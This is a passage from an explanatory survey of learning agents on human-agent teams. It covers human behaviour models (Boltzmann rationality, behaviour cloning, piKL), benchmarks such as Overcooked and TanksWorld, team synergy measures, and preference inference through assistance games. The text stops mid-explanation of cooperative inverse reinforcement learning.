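# Learning agents on human teams: adapting to unpredictable people, exploring safely, and being understood by teammates

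## People and learning agents on one team: the problem and its terms

A human-agent team is a group of people and machines working on one task, in which the machines choose at least some of their own actions. The machine might be a robot on an assembly line, a car, or a program that controls a character in a game. Researchers study such teams for use in defence, health care, space missions and disaster response. Older autonomous machines follow rules that engineers wrote. A learning agent works out its behaviour from experience, so it can cope with situations that no rule covers. However, neither the agent nor its teammates can look up what the other will do next.

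*TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes why it is hard for people and learning agents to work as a team. Even highly skilled people take actions that do not bring the best near-term reward, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose because of a hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that the agent cannot observe and that the task's stated reward does not capture. An agent working with such people has to adapt to them by trying things, which can hurt someone where safety is at stake. The people also need an accurate mental model of the agent (their beliefs about what it can do, when it fails and what it will do next), both during its training and afterward. These demands conflict because the more an agent changes to suit its partner, the faster the partner's mental model of it goes out of date.

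### The tank battle

To study the problem, the Johns Hopkins group built a simulated battle between two teams of tanks. Neutral tanks wander at random among trees, rocks and buildings, and both teams can hit them by accident. Each tank sees only part of the field. When a tank is close enough to an enemy to detect it, it shares the enemy's position with nearby allies, which pass it on to allies near them. Two tanks on the same side can therefore have quite different information about the battle.

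The simulator counts destroyed allies, opponents and neutral tanks separately, and the researcher decides how to combine the counts into a score. In an example from Rivera and colleagues, a tank gains 1 for each enemy it destroys and loses 1 for each ally or neutral tank it destroys and for its own death. With five tanks a side and two neutral tanks, the score runs from −7 to 5. The separate counts matter because a score of 3 could mean that a tank destroyed three enemies without any penalty, or that it destroyed five enemies and both neutral tanks.

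Some of the teammates can be surrogates, which are models that stand in for real people. The group made them by behaviour cloning, in which they recorded people driving tanks and used supervised learning to train a program to copy their actions. Researchers can then vary the skill of these teammates without recruiting more people.

The group published all this as work in progress, without baseline results. A year later, in *The AI Arena*, Staley, Rivera and Llorens (2021) trained a team of tanks in the simulator. Tanks whose penalty for safety violations rose in steps from 0 to 0.3 ended with a better combined score for safety and performance than tanks that faced the full penalty from the start. But all five tanks on the learning team shared a single controller, and the experiment did not address how such a tank would perform alongside a person, which was the distinctive part of the original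 problem.

### Reward, policy and exploration

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train these agents. The agent acts, the situation changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. Over many rounds, the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Exploration means trying unfamiliar actions to find out what they lead to. Without it, an agent can settle on a mediocre policy because it never tries the actions that would earn more reward. A bad experiment wastes a little computing time in a simulator but may seriously injure someone on a shared factory floor, which is why researchers have worked out formal limits on what an agent may try.

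When the agent has a partner, and both receive the same reward, the standard mathematical model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S},\ n,\ \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\ \{\mathcal{O}^i\},\ \mathcal{T},\ \mathcal{R},\ T,\ \gamma,\ \rho_0).$$

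Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world and $n$ the number of players. Player $i$ can take the actions in $\mathcal{A}^i$ and sees only what $\mathcal{O}^i$ lets through. The function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and everybody's actions, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward they share. Play starts from a state drawn from $\rho_0$ and lasts $T$ steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. For a team of one agent, with policy $\pi^A$, and one human, with policy $\pi^H$, the quantity to maximise is the expected total

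$$J(\pi^A, \pi^H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{R}(s_t, a^A_t, a^H_t)\right].$$

The designer controls only $\pi^A$, but the best $\pi^A$ depends on $\pi^H$, which nobody can write down. The model also assumes that everyone has the same $\mathcal{R}$, so it doesn't cover a person with a hidden objective unless someone adds that objective.

### Why beating people is easier than helping them

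Programs trained largely against other programs have done very well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, but these results don't establish that such programs can handle people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show why. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

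In the first tree, the agent and the person are opponents, and whatever one gains the other loses. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, expecting a competent opponent to then go left and limit the agent's payoff to 3. The person mistakenly goes right instead, so the agent gets 7.

In the second tree, the agent and the person share the payoff. The left branch leads to a payoff of 8 if the person then goes right, so the agent goes left. But the person also goes left, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

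The difference is general. Write $u(a,b)$ for the agent's payoff when it plays $a$ and the person replies $b$. The agent plans for $\max_a \min_b u(a,b)$ against an opponent, and for $\max_a \max_b u(a,b)$ with a partner it assumes to be perfect. Once it has moved, it gets *at least* the planned value whatever the opponent replies, but *at most* the planned value whatever the partner replies. So an agent with a badly wrong idea of how people play can still beat them, but the same wrong idea does real damage when the agent is on their side.

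Suppose that going right in the second tree always yields 4. If the person gives the good reply with probability $p$, going left has an expected value of $8p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 7p$, which is more than 4 only when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%. The agent's best move therefore depends on how likely the person is to give the good reply, which the agent can't learn from the rules of the game.

The plan can also fail when the person plays sensibly. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. No human player would guess this, so the team loses when a person takes the hint at face value.

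Mixed teams of people and programs had done well at Dota and at a Capture the Flag game, which is some evidence on the other side. Carroll and colleagues reply that the programs' individual skill, which would help any team, may explain those results. This is a conjecture about those two games, but it fits their own experiment, in which agents trained with a human model scored higher with real people than agents trained only with other agents.

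### Four reasons a person surprises the agent

If a person driving one of the tanks has an easy shot at an enemy but turns away, a program that predicted the shot was wrong about its partner. There are at least four possible reasons for the error.

The driver may have made an error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who err in different ways: some choose somewhat at random, some have false beliefs about what their actions will bring about, some feel losses more sharply than gains, and some look only a step or two ahead. The kind of error matters to an observer because random slips tend to average out over many observations, while a consistent bias does not. When the simulated observer treated a biased person's errors as random, it could estimate what the person wanted less accurately than if it had ignored the person's behaviour altogether.

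The driver may instead have a different aim, such as protecting a neutral tank behind the enemy. Training often leaves out such aims unintentionally. Designers commonly train a pool of practice partners first, then train the final agent to work with them. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out that every practice partner in this method pursues the game's own reward. The final agent therefore never trains with a partner that has a different aim.

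Watching a person for longer will not reliably show whether an action was intended or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable account of how the person turns wishes into actions. A driver who always spares neutral tanks may want to spare them, or may want to destroy them and fail every time. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because the perverse account is about as simple as the sensible one. The agent's designer therefore has to assume something about people that observation alone cannot supply.

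The third possibility is that the driver has different information, because a second enemy has come into view outside the agent's range. The surprising action is then useful evidence of something the agent can't see. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a kitchen game in which only one cook can see the recipe and the other must work it out from the ingredients the first one picks up. If the second cook treats every unexpected ingredient as a mistake, it will not learn the recipe.

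Finally, the driver may have learned over several rounds that the agent always takes the easy shot, and now leaves it to the agent and does something else. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt in a similar way to agents that always took one route to the serving counter, even when someone stood in the way. People figured out the route and kept clear of it. A cloned surrogate with a fixed policy cannot adapt like this, so a test against surrogates leaves out one of the main ways real teams improve. Because people learn from the agent, its own behavior also helps make its records of them outdated.

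The agent should take the shot itself if the driver slipped, and hold fire if the driver is protecting someone. If the driver has seen a new threat, the agent should look where the driver is looking, and if the driver is relying on the agent, it should do what it did last time. Real people do all four, but researchers have mostly studied them one at a time. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes work in which the robot first modelled the person as a perfect collaborator, then as an imperfect one, then as someone with different aims, and finally as someone whose internal state it had to estimate from behaviour.

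### Overcooked, the usual test

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll and colleagues built for their experiment. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both players 20 points, so a score of 200 means ten soups. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Carroll and colleagues scored games of 400 steps.

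There are five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. In Coordination Ring, they must agree on which way to go round. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup without the other. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but less obvious strategy is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

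The situation in the second game tree also occurs here. Suppose one pot holds a finished soup and another is partly full. The human is well placed to add an onion and the agent is well placed to deliver the soup, so that is the best plan. But the human is standing next to the dishes and is evidently about to pick one up. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal expects the human to turn round for an onion, so it keeps heading for the dishes, and both cooks end up fetching dishes for one soup.

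Scores from different papers are often not comparable because scoring rules and game lengths vary. Carroll's rules give 20 points per soup. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) gives 1 point per soup and uses games of 1,000 steps. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which tested agents with 73 people in two of the original kitchens, uses games of 200 steps.

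A bigger limitation of the original game is that both cooks can see everything, so neither can be surprised by the other acting on information it lacks. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) made this possible by restricting what each cook can see and hiding the recipe from some of them. They also found that when independently trained agents fail together in the original kitchens, the main cause is that each agent's partner leads it into situations it never met in training. Clashing plans matter much less, so poor scores in the original game are weak evidence that two players had incompatible plans. Chirra and colleagues report that the best results on the new version now come from coding agents, which are language models that write a policy as a computer program and refine it by testing. The policies' partners were other independently produced programs, so we can't yet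 tell from this result how the policies would do with people.

A high score doesn't prove that teammates cooperated, either, because one good player can earn it with little help from the other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measured how much the human and the agent relied on each other's actions in Overcooked, and found little reliance even with leading agents that scored highly.

### Team synergy

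This raises the question of what to compare a team's score with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two answers. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the human alone. *Team synergy* is the stricter comparison, with whichever member does better alone:

$$\text{synergy} = \text{team} - \max(\text{human alone},\ \text{machine alone}).$$

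They illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier study. In classifying pictures of birds, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the machine's advice 90%, a synergy of 9 percentage points. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the machine alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. The machine's help improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but the synergy was −4 because the machine was more accurate alone.

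The second pattern is more typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI from 420 papers and found that teams beat people working alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of 171 comparisons that also tested the machine alone, teams fell short of their better member by about a third of a standard deviation. The 2024 analysis found the same pattern with mostly older systems, but in more than 95% of its setups, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The results may therefore not carry over to tanks and kitchens, where people and machines act side by side in real time.

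The measure also fails when one member can do nothing alone. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve soup alone, so a single soup counts as synergy however badly the pair plays. The 2024 analysis excluded such tasks because it required a score for each member working alone.

A team can also do better on average even though the machine's help makes people do worse on some questions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) re-examined three question-answering tasks in which teams beat their better member by 3.5, 4.9 and 4.3 percentage points. The gains came from the questions the machine got right. On all 23 questions it got wrong, people with its help did worse than people without it.

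## Choosing a model of how the human teammate behaves

An agent that works with a person needs to predict what the person will do next. Its designer supplies a human model, a program that takes the current situation and gives a probability for each action the person might take. The designer can assume that the person plays almost perfectly, or that they play well apart from random slips. The designer can also record people doing the task and train a program to copy them, with or without added planning. Models that assume good play require the designer to know what the person is trying to achieve. A pure copy needs recordings instead, and a copy with planning needs both.

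### Good play, with and without slips

To model a near-perfect teammate, the designer writes down the task's reward and trains a policy to maximise it. The agent then plans as if that policy were the person. This method needs no recordings of people, but it can fail when the person acts less than ideally, as in the kitchen with two pots.

The usual remedy is to add noise, in a model that researchers call Boltzmann rationality. The modelled person picks the best action most often, and picks a worse one less often the more it would cost:

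$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(a) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(a)).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing well from then on. The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better action. If two actions are worth 10 and 8, the person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$, which is 88% when $\beta$ is 1, 55% when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 50% when $\beta$ is 0.

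Only the gap between the values matters, so actions worth 110 and 108 give the same percentages. The gap depends on how the task is scored, so a $\beta$ from one task is hard to reuse in another. If an Overcooked soup earns 20 points in one version of the game and 1 point in another, a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the first describes the same person as a $\beta$ of 2 in the second.

A cruder alternative to the Boltzmann formula assumes that the person takes the best action with probability $q$ and otherwise picks from all the actions at random. *High-Level Human Intention Learning for Cooperative Decision-Making* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2024) uses either this rule or the Boltzmann formula for a rescue team whose machines must guess which job a human teammate has taken on. With six actions and $q$ at 0.7, the rule gives the best action a probability of 75% and each of the others 5%. It therefore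 makes a disastrous mistake as likely as a harmless one, whereas the Boltzmann formula makes the disastrous mistake less likely.

Noisy models are popular because they need little data. If the designer knows the reward, a short record of behaviour is enough to fit $\beta$, and an agent can re-estimate it during the task to judge how far to trust its predictions. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$, so that the modelled person can be reliable in some situations and erratic in others. In this model, however, mistakes in a given situation are still random and independent of one another.

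### Why independent slips miss habits

People tend to repeat their mistakes. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's preference for a short walk still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first.

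This follows from the formula. Once the current situation is known, nothing the person did earlier changes the probabilities:

$$P(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, s_t) = P(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Lin and colleagues explicitly make this assumption about a person with a given goal. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that it is wrong because people repeat their behavior, whether from muscle memory, fixed biases or a limited ability to think things through.

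The second game tree from the previous section shows how much reward the mistake can lose. The agent should go left only if the person gives the good reply more than 43% of the time. A Boltzmann model never puts that probability below 50%, because even at the lowest value, $\beta = 0$, it assumes the person chooses at random. So the agent goes left whatever value of $\beta$ its designer picks. If the person habitually gives the bad reply, the team gets 1 every round when it could have had 4, and more observation won't correct the agent as long as it treats the rewards as known.

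Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to suppose that the person settles on a whole policy, instead of choosing afresh each time. A policy's probability depends on its expected total reward $J(\pi)$:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta\, J(\pi)).$$

The agent starts with the Boltzmann policy distribution as its guess about how the person will behave, and updates that guess by Bayes' rule as it watches the person act.

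For example, suppose route B is worth 10 and route A is worth 8, and there are only two possible policies, one that takes A nine days in ten and one that takes B nine days in ten. Their average daily values are 8.2 and 9.8, so with $\beta$ at 1, the policy that favors A has a starting probability of 17%, and the predicted chance of A on the first day is 23%. After one day on route A, the predicted chance of A the next day is 62%. After four days on route A, it is 90%. An ordinary Boltzmann model with the same $\beta$ predicts a 12% chance of A every day.

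A real task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the situation and a string of random numbers as input, with each string producing a different policy. Training favoured policies that scored well and differed from one another. They then simulated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict the next action from the game so far. The method needs no recordings of people if the designer knows the reward.

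On recordings of people playing three of the Overcooked kitchens, neither the ordinary Boltzmann model nor a policy trained by self-play predicted the players better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players, though it could learn about each player only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

The results for teamwork were less clear. An agent trained with the new model worked better with a simulated human than one trained with the ordinary Boltzmann model. But giving the agent a memory of its partner's earlier actions made little difference, though it should have let the agent exploit its partner's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because such agents are hard to train. Their model also assumes that people act almost optimally, so it would fail to predict a very poor player.

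### Copying recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning, the method used for the surrogate tank drivers, makes no assumptions about rewards. The clone learns people's habits and odd conventions if they are in the recordings. But the designer has to collect recordings of the specific task, and a clone trained in one kitchen may be of little use in another.

Clones also tend to play worse than the people they copy, partly because their errors compound. A clone that goes wrong on 1% of steps makes about four errors in a 400-step game of Overcooked. Each error can put it in a situation the recorded players rarely reached, such as facing a wall with an onion in its hands. It has few examples to follow there, so it is more likely to go wrong again. A designer who tests the clone only on recorded situations will not notice this problem, because the people in the recordings kept the game on course.

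Skilled play that depends on thinking ahead is also hard to copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses Maia, a set of chess programs trained only to imitate people at different levels. The version that copies players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than they are, except in very fast games, where people have no time to plan either. But the versions that copy weak players can be stronger than the players they copy, because weak players make different mistakes, which average out when the program plays the most common move.

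### Adding planning to the copy

Jacob and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called piKL. It starts from a cloned policy $\tau$ and looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns more reward without straying far from the clone:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are and is zero when they match. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of straying. For a single decision, the solution is

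$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp(Q(a)/\lambda).$$

If the clone gives every action the same probability, piKL reduces to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. So piKL can be thought of as Boltzmann rationality that starts from people's habits instead of from equal probabilities. If the two actions are again worth 10 and 8, and people took the worse one 90% of the time in the recordings, piKL with $\lambda$ at 10 gives the better action a probability of 12%, close to the clone's 10%. That probability rises to 45% with $\lambda$ at 1 and to practically 100% with $\lambda$ at 0.1.

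In games such as chess, a program has to look several moves ahead to estimate an action's value. It uses tree search to simulate many possible continuations, with more simulations for moves to which the clone assigns high probability. Raising a setting called $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ keeps the result closer to the clone, much as raising $\lambda$ does.

In chess and Go, adding a moderate amount of search to a clone of human play made it both stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, from 51.1% to 51.3% for those rated around 1100, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. At some settings, the program with search also won more than 90% of its games against the clone alone. The smaller gain in prediction for weaker chess players makes sense if stronger players plan further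 ahead, so that planning explains more of what they do.

The strength of the pull towards the clone, $\lambda$, can therefore represent a player's skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a training method that draws $\lambda$ from a range of values to simulate players of different skill levels. The cloned policy stays the same throughout, so all the simulated players stay within human conventions.

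### Eight models of a Minecraft builder

Maia learned from roughly 10 million games at each level. Someone who builds an agent for a new task will have far less data, so a comparison by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, is more informative about ordinary human-agent teams. In their version of the building game *Minecraft*, a person builds a house from a blueprint that an assistant can't see. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint or communicating with the builder, except by watching what the builder did.

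They made eight models of the human teammate. Two were trained without recordings, using only the reward. One of these used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, adjusted to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, which adds tree search. Three more were clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions and all the sessions together. The last three each applied piKL to one of the clones.

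Laidlaw and colleagues measured prediction error by cross entropy, the average of $-\log P(a)$ over the actions people took, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 15%. That is good in a game with more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment. They also let each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with real people's.

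| Model | Error, person alone | Error, person with assistant | Built after 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
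| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models were bad at both. They had almost finished the house after five minutes, when real people were less than halfway, and they rarely predicted what people did. The PPO model's error is worse than the roughly 9.9 it would have scored by giving equal probability to 20,000 actions, because it made wrong predictions with high confidence.

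The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. The piKL models were slightly less accurate but built at close to human speed, partly because of tuning. The model trained on all sessions had built 60% of the house after five minutes with $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ at 10, but only 36% with it at 50. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 partly because it matched people's speed. In this experiment, one setting fit both accuracy and speed reasonably well, but a designer with no record of how fast people work would not know which setting to use.

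When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the best clone's memory of earlier steps, its error in predicting solo builders rose from 1.89 to 2.13. People's earlier actions did help predict their later ones, as Laidlaw and Dragan had argued. A model with memory can also infer during a session whether a builder is fast or slow.

Finally, they trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the reward-based models did worst, and those trained with piKL did best overall, although the clones had lower prediction error. So prediction error alone is a poor way to choose a model to train with. A model that predicts each step well but goes wrong halfway through building a house gives the assistant little practice at finishing one. Laidlaw and colleagues then used the piKL model trained on all sessions to train the assistant they tested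 with real people.

### Building in human limits

Five people are few to learn from, and some tasks have no recordings at all. The reward-based models built too fast partly because nothing limited how quickly they could react. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) adds such limits. Its simulated people try to score as highly as they can, but they see the game late and imperfectly.

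The game is a version of *Lunar Lander* in which one player fires the main engine of a spacecraft and the other fires the side thrusters. Simmons and colleagues based their simulated people's limits on published research on human perception and movement. Each simulated person takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to see and think about what is happening, and a further 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key. Every press lasts at least 80 milliseconds, and the person needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover after an action. They also don't notice small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers varied the group by giving each member slightly different limits, rather than by inventing different aims.

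They compared 45 of these constrained agents with 45 ordinary agents and 20 real beginners, all playing alone. Across 22 measures of playing style, the constrained agents were 4.12 away from the real players and the ordinary agents were 7.41 away. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The limits therefore made the agents play more like people, though they were still easy to tell apart from them. The clearest improvement was in jitter, or rapid bursts of direction changes. Real players made 0.43 of these bursts a second, constrained agents 1.39 and ordinary agents 9.73.

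The constrained agents differ from people mostly in being too active. People used no controls 45% of the time, compared with only 31% for the constrained agents. The ordinary agents happened to match people almost exactly on this measure. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, about twice as long as the constrained agents. The constrained agents were also too similar to each other, and how long they held down the main engine varied less than a third as much as it did among people.

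It isn't known yet whether such partners help an agent work with real people. Simmons and colleagues trained agents with them and paired the agents with unfamiliar simulated partners. With the same partners, these agents did about as well as agents trained by two leading methods that also use no human data. The researchers plan a study in which 100 people will play with the agents.

### Separating aims from errors

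All of these models are judged by how well they predict what people do. An agent often also needs to know what its teammate *wants*, and even perfect prediction is not enough for that. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any reward. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which covers everything that turns wishes into actions, including the person's biases. Observation can at best reveal the policy $\pi = p(R)$, but for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and still produces $\pi$.

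More data doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person will do in every situation. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the agent either. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward compatible with the person's behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, because three of them are about as simple as any explanation can be. In the first, the person wants nothing and just acts this way. In the second, they want to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeed. In the third, they want to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fail. A short program can generate any of these from the policy alone. A sensible explanation is more complex because it has to include the strength of each bias. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann mention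 an experiment in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This matters less for a designer who only needs predictions. A clone of the tank driver who spares neutral tanks can predict that the driver will keep sparing them, without modeling the reason. An agent meant to help the driver needs the reason, because it determines whether the agent should also spare the tanks or destroy them on the driver's behalf.

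People infer each other's aims all the time, so it must be possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how competent they are, and that a machine needs some of these too. The Boltzmann formula is itself such an assumption, since it rules out a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want. A machine could also look at how someone reaches a decision. If Alice calls a bet at poker, she may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. She takes the same action for different reasons, and examining her calculation would reveal which if she were a program whose code we could read. For a human, we would need to know what the activity in their brain refers to.

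Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, investigated how few assumptions about human biases an agent needs. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. If the agent treats human mistakes as random, it can't infer whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias is also risky. If the designer assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasures, the agent may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

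Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this doesn't rule out that the person wants the opposite of what their behaviour suggests and always fails to get it. To exclude that explanation, they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

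They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, some short-sighted, some overconfident and some also noisy. The score was the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred aims. Assuming an optimal person gave an average score of 67%, and assuming a Boltzmann-rational one gave 80%. Learning the planner gave about 90% when some aims were known, and about 86% when the network instead started out as a model of an optimal person. Without that starting point the score fell to about 3%, so almost all of that version's success depended on assuming that people are roughly competent, which is consistent with the theorem.

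Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the method because neural networks plan imprecisely. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning model scored 98% and the learned models scored 86 to 87%. But the exact model scored only 9% when an otherwise optimal person made random slips, and it averaged 72% across all twelve simulated people. For a designer who does not know what kind of errors to expect, the learned planner looks better than Shah and colleagues' summary suggests. However, the tests involved simple simulated people on small grids, and the method used 8,000 demonstrations.

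An observer who models a person's bias correctly can learn more about that person's preferences than they could from watching a rational person. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who has to pass a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about their preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, so an observer who knows they are an optimist can tell which one it is.

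## Inferring what the human teammate wants

An agent can use a human model in reverse to infer what a person probably wants from what they did. It must then decide whether to act on its best guess, ask the person, or keep watching. Researchers usually study this decision as an *assistance game*, in which the human and the agent share a reward that only the human knows at the start.

### From hidden goals to a two-player game

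Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, consider a person who picks a goal from a known list, such as a folder on a computer. An assistant sees everything the person does but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant can use its turn to do nothing. After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates the probability of every goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

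$$P(g \mid o_1,\ldots,o_t) \propto P(g \mid o_1,\ldots,o_{t-1})\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

Here $o_1,\ldots,o_t$ are the assistant's observations so far, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is the human model's probability that someone with goal $g$ would take action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. A goal gains probability if it makes the observed action more likely than the other goals do.

Finding the assistant's best policy is very hard in general, but Fern and colleagues also study an easier version in which the person is competent and accepts any useful help, and an unwanted offer does no harm. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit what it has seen and offers the help that suits the largest share of them. Every rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with 1,024 equally likely folders, the assistant makes at most ten wrong suggestions. This guarantee doesn't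 apply to a tank that might fire at the wrong target, because a wrong guess there does harm.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player in the game, where Fern and colleagues had treated them as part of the environment. They define the game as

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \rangle.$$

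The states $\mathcal{S}$, the transition probabilities $T$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ work as in a Dec-POMDP. The human chooses actions from $\mathcal{A}^H$ and the robot from $\mathcal{A}^R$. The new element is $\Theta$, the set of aims the human might have. At the start, a state and an aim $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$, and only the human sees $\theta$. Both players then act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.

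A person who is a player in the game has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot that has watched them then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they were working alone, they would make two staples. But a robot that assumes they are working alone would conclude that they much prefer staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total rises to 51. The best way to show a robot what you want can therefore differ from the best way to do the task yourself, and a robot that interprets every action as that of an expert working alone will misread a person who is teaching it well.

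Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current belief about $\theta$, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve the game and drops the requirement that the human be rational. But the solution describes what two players could achieve if they had agreed on their policies beforehand, which a person and a new robot have not done.

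Designers therefore often fix the person's policy $\pi_H$ to a human model and look for the agent's best response. This leaves only one decision-maker. The person's next action becomes a chance event, like a change in the weather, whose probability depends on the state and the hidden aim:

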